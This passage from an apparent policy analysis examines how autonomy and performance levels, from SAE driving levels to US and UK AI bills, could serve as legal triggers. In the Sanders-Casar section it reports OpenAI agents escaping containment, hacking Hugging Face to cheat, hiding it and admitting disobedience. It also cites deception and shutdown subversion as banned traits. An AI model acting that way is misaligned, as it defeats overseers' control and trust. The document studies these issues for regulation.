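J3016 states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". Tests cannot conclusively establish a feature's level, because the level describes what the manufacturer intends the feature and the driver to do. Poor performance does not change the level. A feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 when it meets a road it cannot handle, and a driver who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still responsible for taking over.

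Letting manufacturers assign their own systems' levels makes sense in engineering, because designers need to know what they are trying to build. It is riskier in law, because a company then supplies the fact that decides whether a rule applies to it. Under the US federal policy of September 2016, manufacturers were to determine their own systems' levels, and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, would advise them if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. That policy was guidance, so a wrong level had few direct consequences.

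#### California and the Level 2 label

California law requires a permit to test or deploy autonomous vehicles on public roads. Regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in 2018 applied the term to vehicles at Levels 3, 4 and 5 of the 2016 edition of J3016, so a Level 2 feature needed no permit. Companies testing autonomous vehicles had to train their test drivers, report collisions, and submit yearly counts of how often a person had to take over.

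Uber had challenged the boundary before those regulations existed. In December 2016 it began carrying passengers in self-driving prototypes in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars were not autonomous under state law because an employee had to monitor them. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week. Uber moved the cars to Arizona and obtained a California permit the following year.

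Tesla made a similar argument with more success. Its "Full Self-Driving" software steers, changes lanes and makes turns on city streets, but Tesla tells drivers to supervise it at all times. In late 2020 the company told the DMV that the city-streets feature was Level 2 and that it expected the finished version to remain Level 2. Customers could therefore use it on public roads without Tesla having to meet the conditions of a testing permit.

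Critics pointed to Tesla's public promises of cars that would need no driver. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that a prototype should be assigned the level its designers are aiming for, because the safety driver is there for the test and isn't part of the design. On that view, Tesla's customers were testing an autonomous car. Tesla could reply that J3016 bases the level on the manufacturer's stated intention, which Tesla had given. J3016 had no rule for choosing between a company's letters to a regulator and its chief executive's predictions to investors.

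The DMV told Tesla in January 2022 that it was reconsidering its position. Its formal case that year instead accused Tesla of misleading advertising over the product's names, which proved easier than showing that the product's level was wrong. California also passed a law against marketing a driver-assistance feature as if it made a car autonomous. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had been misleading, but gave the company time to correct it before any suspension of sales.

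Mercedes-Benz received a permit in 2023 for a Level 3 feature that worked in daylight, on certain highways, at up to 40 miles an hour. Tesla's feature attempted far more kinds of driving and needed no permit. That outcome is defensible because a Mercedes driver was allowed to look away from the road. But it shows that a trigger based on autonomy can require a review of the more limited product and exempt the more ambitious one.

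In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 features as well as those at Levels 3 to 5, so a manufacturer could no longer avoid reporting by describing its product as driver assistance.

#### The United Kingdom's self-driving test

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses its own "self-driving test" instead of SAE's levels. A vehicle passes if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously using a particular feature, and if it can do so "safely and legally". It travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The Secretary of State decides whether to authorise a vehicle, guided by safety principles that must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers".

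The maker's intention still matters but is no longer enough. A company that claims its car can drive itself has to satisfy the Government that the car can do so safely, so the test covers both autonomy and performance.

A company could still avoid the test by saying that a driver must supervise, but it would lose the benefits of authorisation under the Act. In an authorised vehicle, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most offences that arise from how the car drives itself, and the company behind the feature takes on responsibility for it. Without authorisation, the person remains the driver in law and the company may not market the car as self-driving. Manufacturers therefore want self-driving status and apply for it, whereas in California a higher level mainly meant needing permits and reports.

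The UK scheme has little track record. In 2025 the Government said it aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

### Where the comparison with AGI levels breaks down

SAE J3016 is a precedent for autonomy levels, but it offers much less support for a trigger based on performance. Morris and colleagues' classification shows the difference, since they say a car at SAE Level 5 would probably be a narrow AI at performance Level 4 or 5. SAE's levels did not require a comparison with skilled adults or a rule for combining test scores. "Expert AGI" requires both, so the long use of driving levels in law is no evidence that officials could apply that label.

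The incentives do carry over to AI. A developer facing a review at Autonomy Level 5 could add an "approve" button and describe the product as Level 4, much as Tesla kept its feature at Level 2 by requiring supervision. Anthropic's experiment suggests that such a button might achieve little. A regulator could examine how people use the button, including how often they refuse a request and whether they catch mistakes planted by testers.

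An AI rule would also be better if it required a statement of operating conditions, as SAE does for driving features. A deployment could be described by its autonomy level, its tools, the accounts it can reach and its spending limit. These conditions are easier to list for cars, because driving is a single activity that depends on things like roads, speeds and weather, while a general agent may receive a request that nobody listed.

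A car manufacturer also controls most of what determines a feature's level. It builds the sensors, writes the software and decides when the driver must pay attention. Thousands of customers make the equivalent decisions for a general model after its release. A pre-release review can examine the model's capabilities and the permissions the developer offers, but the clinics' purchasing agent had no autonomy level until the clinics connected it to their bank account.

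The British standard of a careful and competent driver has no ready equivalent for other AI systems either. Courts have judged driving for over a century, and governments have long records of crashes. For a purchasing agent, a regulator might borrow the standard of a careful and competent buyer. For a system that also writes software, advises patients and negotiates contracts, the regulator would need a separate standard for each job, and would again have to choose tasks and people to compare the system with.

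## Bills and proposals that use human-level or expert-level performance as a trigger

Since 2023, campaigners and members of Congress have used phrases such as "human expert level" in proposals for licences, liability rules and prison sentences, though none of these proposals is law. Researchers have not yet settled which tasks and which people such a level refers to.

Several proposals come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. In 2023 it published a framework whose top tier is for systems with "AGI potential". Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sets out a second set of tiers, based on autonomy, generality and intelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, added liability rules in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*.

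In the US Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a testing bill in 2025, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban in September 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links such bills in the United States and Britain to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. ControlAI's draft British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has the same aim but does not compare AI with people.

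| Text | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023, top tier | "Potential to enable" AI that does all economically valuable cognitive tasks "at human expert level"; also a compute trigger | An international agency approves the safety plan before training and certifies a formal proof of safety before deployment |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025, Tier 3 | Strong autonomy, generality and intelligence, the last meaning that the system matches human experts | National authorities approve the plan before training and certify a formal proof before deployment |
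| Aguirre's liability rules, 2025 | "Highly general, capable, and autonomous" | Liability for any harm without proof of fault, unless an exemption applies |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S.2938), 2025 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; a separate definition of superintelligence | Government testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations |
| Sanders-Casar bill (S.5493), 2026 | Abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of tasks, or the ability to disempower humanity, or one "precursor" trait | Prohibition, with up to 20 years in prison |
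| ControlAI's British draft, 2026 | Able to seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | Prohibition, with up to life in prison |

### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

The top tier of the 2023 framework covers any system with the potential to enable AGI, "alone or in combination with other available techniques". The framework defines AGI as AI that can do *all* economically valuable cognitive tasks at human expert level. A system that was worse than experts at one such task would therefore not be AGI, but it could still be in the top tier.

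Those words greatly lower the threshold. Almost any strong language model might become part of an AGI once someone adds better memory, more tools and a loop that lets it act. A regulator could therefore place a model in the top tier years before it matched experts, and the developer would have no obvious way to show that the model lacked the potential. With the compute trigger, the developer can at least calculate whether a model reaches 10²⁷ operations.

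The 2025 standards replace potential with a count. A system's tier, from 0 to 3, is the number of these properties that it has to a high degree:

- *Autonomy*: it performs tasks of many steps, or takes complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight.
- *Generality*: it has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones.
- *Intelligence*: it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

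The duties increase with the count:

| Tier | Strong in | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No duty | No duty |
| 1 | One | No duty | National authorities audit the system, including by trying to make it misbehave |
| 2 | Two | The developer registers with its national authority | Authorities approve the company's estimate that the risk of major harm is below a set limit |
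| 3 | All three | The national authority approves a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a formal proof that the system meets its specifications |
| 4 | Any system above a compute cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

The Future of Life Institute put AlphaFold in Tier 1 because it predicts protein shapes better than any human but is neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3 was also in Tier 1 because it would attempt almost anything but was often wrong. OpenAI's o3 was in Tier 2 because it combined GPT-3's breadth with human-level reasoning and PhD-level answers in science.

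This count would treat the dental clinics' two products more sensibly than a trigger set at Expert performance. Both use a general model that falls short of experts. The drafting aid is strong only in generality, so it is in Tier 1. The purchasing agent also acts without supervision once the clinics stop checking its orders, which moves it to Tier 2 and a stricter review.

Aguirre's version of the tiers would remove that difference with a small change of wording. It treats a system as autonomous if it performs long tasks unsupervised "or can easily be made to" do so. The clinics turned their model into a purchasing agent by connecting it to a database and a bank account, which suggests that the drafting aid could easily be made autonomous too. Under Aguirre's wording, a developer could not avoid the higher tier by adding an "approve" button. However, the same duties would also apply to almost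 every product built on a capable model, however cautiously the customer used it.

Stockfish, a free chess program, outplays every chess expert, so it counts as strong in intelligence under the institute's own wording. Tier 1 would therefore require national authorities to audit it wherever anyone could use it. Aguirre avoids this odd result by making the Tier 1 duty depend on risk and use.

Neither version defines how skilled a "human expert" must be. If the phrase means a typical qualified professional, a system that matches experts is at about the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which is only Competent on DeepMind's scale. If it means a leading specialist, the system might have to reach the 99th percentile. A developer whose system is near the line between Tier 2 and Tier 3 would have good reason to prefer the second definition because it sets a higher threshold.

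That line matters because a developer in Tier 3 would have to prove mathematically that the system is controllable and will never resist being turned off. The institute expected AI to help write code that people could verify this way. But someone would still have to define "controllable" mathematically in a way that covers situations nobody has listed, and until then the requirement for approval is effectively a ban. The institute would probably accept that, since it argues that controllable "Tool AI", built for specific problems, can deliver almost all the benefits people expect from AGI.

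### Liability in place of permission

Aguirre's liability rules would let a company build a system that is strong in all three properties, but would make the company pay for harm the system causes. He would classify creating and operating such a system as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a category that American courts have applied to blasting with explosives. The company would then be strictly liable, so a victim would have to prove that the system caused the harm but not that anyone was careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

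A company could return to the ordinary rules, under which a victim has to prove fault, by qualifying for one of several safe harbours:

- The developer trained and runs the model with at least ten times less computing power than Aguirre's proposed caps.
- The system is weak, meaning roughly that it is below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and limited set of tasks.
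- It is passive, with very little ability to act without direct human control, even after modest modification.
- The developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable, or show that the expected harm is negligible.

To claim a safe harbour based on compute, the developer only has to supply credible estimates. To claim any of the other safe harbours, it must write a safety case that an agency or an accredited auditor must approve. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the system best, instead of on the regulator.

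The word "intended" weakens this arrangement. A company could say it intends its model for drafting routine emails, which the model does no better than a good secretary, while customers use it to design chemical processes. California's regulators had a similar problem when Tesla described the intended role of its drivers. The auditor should judge the system on the tasks that customers can foreseeably give it, whatever use the company describes.

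A vague standard does less damage in a liability rule than in a criminal one. If a court wrongly decides that a harmless system matches human experts, the company pays nothing, because nobody has been hurt. But liability applies only after harm has occurred. It gives a company a reason to be careful before release but doesn't give anyone the power to inspect the system, and no company could pay for the largest disasters that Aguirre wants to prevent.

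### Testing bills in Washington

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It sorted systems into four tiers of concern, at first mainly by training compute, and used performance tests to identify systems that were more capable than their compute suggested. A test score is easier to prove in court than "human expert level", but a score written into a statute quickly becomes outdated. For example, ARC-AGI-3 results rose within six months of the test's release.

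The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also uses compute to define the systems it covers. It would set up a Department of Energy testing programme for "advanced" systems. Congress Docket reports that these are systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless Congress approves a different definition proposed by the department. The programme would include classified tests and attempts to break the systems' safeguards. Anyone who violated the bill's requirements would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

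This bill defines superintelligence separately. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists three elements: the AI can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains", and it could potentially modify itself to get around human control. The programme uses this definition to identify what to look for and plan for, with options that extend to nationalisation. The compute figure, rather than this definition, determines who has to submit a system for testing.

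The definition is loose enough that two summaries of it disagree. Congress Docket describes the required performance as "superhuman", whereas "match or exceed" also covers a system that only equals human performance. That could be the difference between Level 5 and Level 2 on DeepMind's scale. The ambiguity is tolerable in a list of things for officials to study, but a year later nearly the same words appeared in a bill that would impose prison sentences.

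### The Sanders-Casar ban

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get the department's approval before deploying it.

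#### The sponsors' case

Casar and Sanders mainly argue that AI companies admit they may lose control of what they are building. Sanders told reporters it would be irresponsible to let the companies make their products more advanced in those circumstances, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic.

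The sponsors also cite the companies' own promises. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards could not keep up, and argued that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. Casar said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk.

They could also point to a recent incident. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors.

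Some people in the industry support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create*).

#### Two definitions of superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system needs to meet only one of them. The first definition covers AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government.

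The word "match" makes the first definition much broader than the bill's title suggests. DeepMind reserves "superintelligence" for a general system that outperforms every human, but this bill also applies the term to a system that only equals people. In press coverage, Roll Call and Cappelletti both describe the ban as covering systems that *exceed* human cognition, which is a higher threshold than the one in the sponsors' summary.

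The definition also does not specify which humans or which tasks, and "a broad range" may require less than "most" domains, the wording in the Hawley-Blumenthal definition. The hypothetical system in the rating example matched or exceeded the median skilled adult in nine of ten task families. That is surely a broad range, so the system would be a banned superintelligence, even though it would be rated only Emerging, because it learns slowly, if a rating required a pass in every family.

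The phrase "can easily be modified" would prevent a developer from escaping the ban by running its model at a low setting during testing, or by withholding a tool that any customer could add in an afternoon. But how easy a modification is depends on who makes it. Retraining a model on a few thousand examples is easy for a specialist with rented computers but impossible for most people. This problem is greatest for models with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot control or even observe what others do to them. A drafter could reduce the uncertainty by specifying the budget, skill and time allowed for the modification.

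The second definition depends less on comparison with people, but "undermining" is vague. A propaganda tool may undermine a government without being able to overthrow it. A court would probably read the word together with the reference to disempowering humanity, which should exclude most such tools.

#### The precursor traits

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, as Del Schlangen quotes it in the libertarian magazine Reason. The first of the six characteristics listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking. Roll Call reports that the list also includes the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

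According to Schlangen, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of the traits, including for internal use. This would apply to a university that kept a downloaded copy of such a model for safety research. Deception is an especially broad trait, because a model that bluffs well at poker has deceived a human. A narrower text would cover only deception of the people responsible for overseeing the system.

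Schlangen argues that the ban therefore covers AI already in use. He cites the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". He also cites METR, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research. He writes that it is debatable whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but that the word "automate" has no such qualification.

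This objection is strong because it assumes the sponsors mean what they say. Casar's public comments do not fully answer it. He told reporters the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs. These comments reassure the maker of a tool for reading X-rays but do not help a company whose general model can already write and run experiments.

The bill's own provisions support a better reply. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. That task makes sense only if some systems have these capabilities when the department first examines them and can lawfully remain once the capabilities are removed. A developer would still want the statute to make this explicit and allow time to comply. Alternatively, the sponsors might accept the objection and say that today's leading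 models are the reason for the bill. The bill would then ban existing AI as well as superintelligence, and legislators should debate it on that basis.

#### Penalties and recklessness

An individual who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means the loss of its legal right to exist or do business. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

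Schlangen points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A research director who had seen a small model improve quickly at hacking, then trained a much larger one without checking it, might be reckless even if she hoped the ability would not appear. It makes sense to cover such conduct because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and few would admit to intending a forbidden trait. But a person can consciously ignore the risk of crossing a line only if she has some idea where the line is.

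Even sympathetic critics want a narrower measure. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supported an AI agency and was open to a temporary pause, possibly lasting several years, but opposed a permanent ban by one country. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for confronting the issue but called for "a more measured approach".

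The bill was never likely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar now talks about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. Schlangen observes that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, so a shorter bill would need its own definition.

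### A British draft without a human yardstick

ControlAI, a campaign group, defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state, so its definition does not have to specify which humans to compare the system with. An AI system qualifies if it can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the Government, the intelligence services or the police.

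This definition is closer to the harm that worries the drafters, and a court would not need a panel of skilled adults to apply it. A narrow system that could disable military communications might meet it even if the system were useless at everything else, while a program that outperformed every human at chess, translation and tax law would not meet it unless those skills also let it defeat the authorities.

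Nobody can safely test whether a system could overcome the army, so a jury would have to rely on experts' predictions. By the time a system had actually done it, prosecution would be of little use. ControlAI therefore relies largely on "precursors" in practice. The Home Secretary would have to specify at least four precursor skills in regulations: cyberattack, human manipulation, acquiring financial resources, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. Each counts only if the system can exercise it "independently".

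The definition of "independently" is one of the best parts of the draft. A system acts independently if the human's part is "nominal or perfunctory", or if a person merely carries out the system's instructions. A company could not avoid the definition by adding an approval button that its staff pressed without reading, as most of Anthropic's testers did with the dangerous command.

The offences are much less carefully limited. The draft makes it a crime to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. Facilitation includes any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill. The clinics' purchasing agent controls money and uses it to buy supplies, which on a literal reading is the skill of acquiring financial resources. A company that deliberately made such agents better at buying supplies could commit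 an offence with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Intending to produce benefits would be no defence. A court would look for a narrower reading, but the drafter should supply one, perhaps by setting a minimum amount of money.

ControlAI's draft also defines recklessness more broadly than ordinary English criminal law does. Since the House of Lords decided *R v G* in 2003, a reckless defendant has generally had to be aware of the risk. Under the draft, a developer would also be reckless if it "failed to give due consideration" to a substantial risk and a reasonable person with the same expertise would have behaved differently. That could include a developer who never noticed the risk. The draft presumes a substantial risk wherever the work has materially improved a precursor skill.

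ControlAI balances this with several protections. Regulations would specify which precautions developers must take, such as filtering hazardous material out of training data. The Home Secretary would have to publish the reasoning behind them and review it at least every six months. Developers who reported accidents could be protected from prosecution under a separate scheme. The draft still needs editing, because its penalty for ignoring the required precautions refers to section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9).

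### Vagueness and fair notice

A vague criminal law is unfair because people can't tell in advance what it prohibits, and because prosecutors gain too much freedom to choose whom to charge. In the United States, courts can strike down a criminal law on either ground under the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) shows how this might apply to AI. A clause in a federal law increased the sentences of people whose earlier crimes involved a serious potential risk of injury. To apply it, judges had to imagine the ordinary way of committing a crime such as attempted burglary, then decide whether that version was risky enough. The Supreme Court held that the uncertainty in these two steps together made the clause void.

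The first Sanders-Casar definition combines uncertainties in a similar way. A jury would have to decide which people's performance counts as "human" and how many tasks make "a broad range". Defence lawyers could call one expert who compared the system with all adults and another who compared it with professionals, and both could be honest. The phrase "could lead to" is even less certain, because it requires a judgment about a system that nobody has built. The list of six traits reduces that problem if it is complete, since a developer could check each trait and ignore the general phrase.

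The *Johnson* judgment also supports the sponsors on one point, because the Court did not object to laws that apply an open standard, such as "substantial risk", to what a defendant actually did. A jury in an AI case would at least have a real system to examine, even if it had to choose the standard to measure it against.

#### The case for open standards

Defenders of a broad definition can point out that criminal law has long used open standards. The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", and violators can face up to ten years in prison. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the Act was too vague. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that a person's fate under the law often depends on judging a matter of degree correctly. Courts later held that some agreements, such as price fixing between competitors, are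 always illegal, and prosecutors concentrated on those.

An exact rule can be easier to evade than an open standard such as "human-level performance". If Congress banned systems that scored over 80% on a named benchmark, a developer could train a dangerous model to score 79%. Under an open standard, a court could consider what the model can actually do. Agencies can also add detail more quickly than Congress by publishing approved tests and examples and answering a company's questions before it begins training.

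This argument is stronger because the likely defendants are large companies. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that economic regulation may be less precise because businesses can be expected to study the law and ask for guidance. The Court also said that more vagueness is tolerable when the penalties are civil. A company that spends billions of dollars on a model can afford lawyers and testers, so "human expert level" might well survive a vagueness challenge as a condition for an inspection or a fine.

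#### What limits that reply in the United States

The same phrase is harder to defend when violating the ban carries 20 years in prison, especially if the ban applies to students and hobbyists who merely possess a model. American courts can sometimes save a vague criminal law by narrowing it, but they need a basis for the narrower meaning. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court saved a broad fraud statute by confining it to bribes and kickbacks, which earlier cases had identified as its core. Courts have no such body of cases on artificial superintelligence. In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the Court declined to rewrite a vague law on violent crime and left that to Congress.

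For forty years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so a judge would now decide independently what "match human cognitive performance" means. On criminal statutes, the Court had already said in *United States v. Apel* (2014) that it had never held that the Government's reading deserves deference.

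Congress can still give an agency express power to define a term, but it must also give the agency what courts call an "intelligible principle" to follow. For example, it might tell the Department of Artificial Intelligence to set the threshold at the point where a system could cause mass casualties or evade human control. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a similar power to temporarily add drugs to the list of banned substances. The Court left open whether Congress must give more detailed guidance when breaking an agency's rule is a crime, so a cautious drafter would assume that it must.

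Later guidance cannot support an earlier prosecution either, because developers are entitled to know what is illegal when they train a model. A definition published in June cannot be used to convict someone who finished a model in March. Antitrust law had decades to develop its categories, and many of its early disputes ended in orders to change business practices rather than prison. A ban meant to stop the first superintelligence would have to work with few earlier cases to clarify its terms.

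British courts can interpret an Act of Parliament narrowly or declare it incompatible with human rights, including the right not to be punished under a law too unclear to follow, but they cannot strike it down. After such a declaration, Parliament would decide whether to amend the Act. A developer prosecuted under ControlAI's draft could argue for a narrow reading of "facilitate" but could not have the offence declared void.

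Either country could give clearer notice by attaching the criminal penalty to a written order about a named system. ControlAI's draft already lets the Home Secretary order a developer to stop a specified activity for up to six months if she reasonably believes that a system's precursor skills are approaching a dangerous level. She must give her grounds, and disobeying the order carries up to two years in prison. The developer might dispute the assessment in court, but it would know what it had to stop doing.

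## Whether a general performance level identifies dangerous systems in time

A trigger set at Expert AGI rests on the assumption that a system becomes dangerous at roughly the time it becomes expert at most cognitive tasks. Some bills in Congress rest on a similar assumption about human-level performance. If the assumption is correct, a regulator might accept a level that is hard to define and expensive to measure, because it would identify dangerous systems while there was still time to act.

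### How closely abilities rise together

The best evidence for a general trigger comes from benchmark scores. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so a high general score gives some warning about skills nobody has tested. Researchers measure this with factor analysis and similar methods, which look for one underlying score, or *general factor*, that explains as much of the variation between models as possible. If it explained all of the variation, a regulator could work out a model's result on every test from that one number.

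Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found that a general factor explained 66% of the variation across 591 models, compared with typically 40 to 50% in people. Later estimates vary. A single factor explained nearly 80% of the variation among 77 open models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), and 75% among 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest figure, 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a larger and more varied set of tests and puts the figure at about half.

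The choice of tests probably explains part of that range. Ilić and Gignac thought the similarity of their benchmarks had inflated their figure, so they declined to call the factor "artificial general intelligence".

Epoch AI also compares benchmarks in pairs and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically. For pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, the median is 0.68.

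These relationships are strong, but a regulator relying on them would still miss many systems. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that only about half of the models in the top tenth on one test are also in the top tenth on the other. If a hazardous skill were that closely related to general ability, a regulator who reviewed the top tenth of models by general score would miss about half of the top tenth for the hazardous skill.

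The true relationship may be weaker among the models a regulator has to compare, which are leading models released within months of one another. Some of Epoch's comparisons include models from as far apart as 2019 and 2025, which almost any benchmark would rank in the same order. Some skills are also nearly unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between a test of short programming problems and a test of hard general knowledge, though such a figure may come from as few as five models.

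DeepMind's levels also depend on ranking AI systems and people together, but a single scale is poorly suited to tests that are trivial for people and hard for models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* encounters this problem when it adds human scores to Epoch's general index.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores rise together. One deep ability may improve everything at once, or many separate abilities may all improve because customers want them and developers pay to train each one. Epoch found weak evidence for separate abilities in a second pattern in the scores, in which Anthropic's models were unusually good at tasks that involve using software and less good at vision and advanced mathematics. This matches the company's priorities.

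Whether a general performance level works as a legal trigger depends partly on how systems acquire their abilities. If one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, a developer would find it hard to build a system with a single dangerous skill and otherwise modest abilities. Developers could more easily add or leave out a dangerous skill if they train each ability separately.

### Hazardous skills out of step with general ability

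Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored high on general performance but was much weaker at hacking. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index on its release in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI, then evaluated it on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% and never gained full control of the target. The leading American models, tested with their safeguards off, gained full control on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

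The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests an explanation. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, K3 would have learned a great deal about programming from those outputs but little about attacks. Whether or not this explanation is right, a general trigger would have overstated K3's danger in hacking.

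Moonshot's next model shows how far a developer can deliberately limit one skill. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to let anyone download the model. On Moonshot's own hacking test, which uses real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. K3.1 Pro still scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

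Under a trigger based on general performance, Moonshot would get no credit for this precaution. But K3 had solved only 33.3% of the same hacking tasks, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. The rest of the improvement came with training that made the model better at many kinds of work. Hacking and ordinary programming overlap heavily, so a general score, especially one that includes programming, probably gives better warning of hacking ability than of skill in a more isolated field such as virology.

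Anthropic made a similar choice with Claude Opus 5. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is close to the company's strongest models on many practical tasks but weaker at cyberattacks, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training.

A developer can also raise one skill quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training an existing model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, in Z.ai's own runs, the model got the best score of any model on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the company delayed releasing the weights to allow time for safety testing. Anyone who downloads a model can also retrain it, which limits the protection Moonshot's cuts can offer.

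Narrow systems are the clearest example of danger that a general trigger can miss. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with a program that designed drug molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. When they told it to seek toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. A list of molecules is far from a weapon, but reviewers of dangerous AI would want to know about such a program. It could not hold a conversation or plan a project, so no trigger that requires breadth would apply to it. Epoch AI similarly warns that its own general index may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its field.

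### Thresholds for one hazardous ability

A *dangerous-capability threshold* avoids this problem by making one hazardous ability the trigger. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that use such thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two for chemical and biological weapons:

| | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
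|---|---|---|
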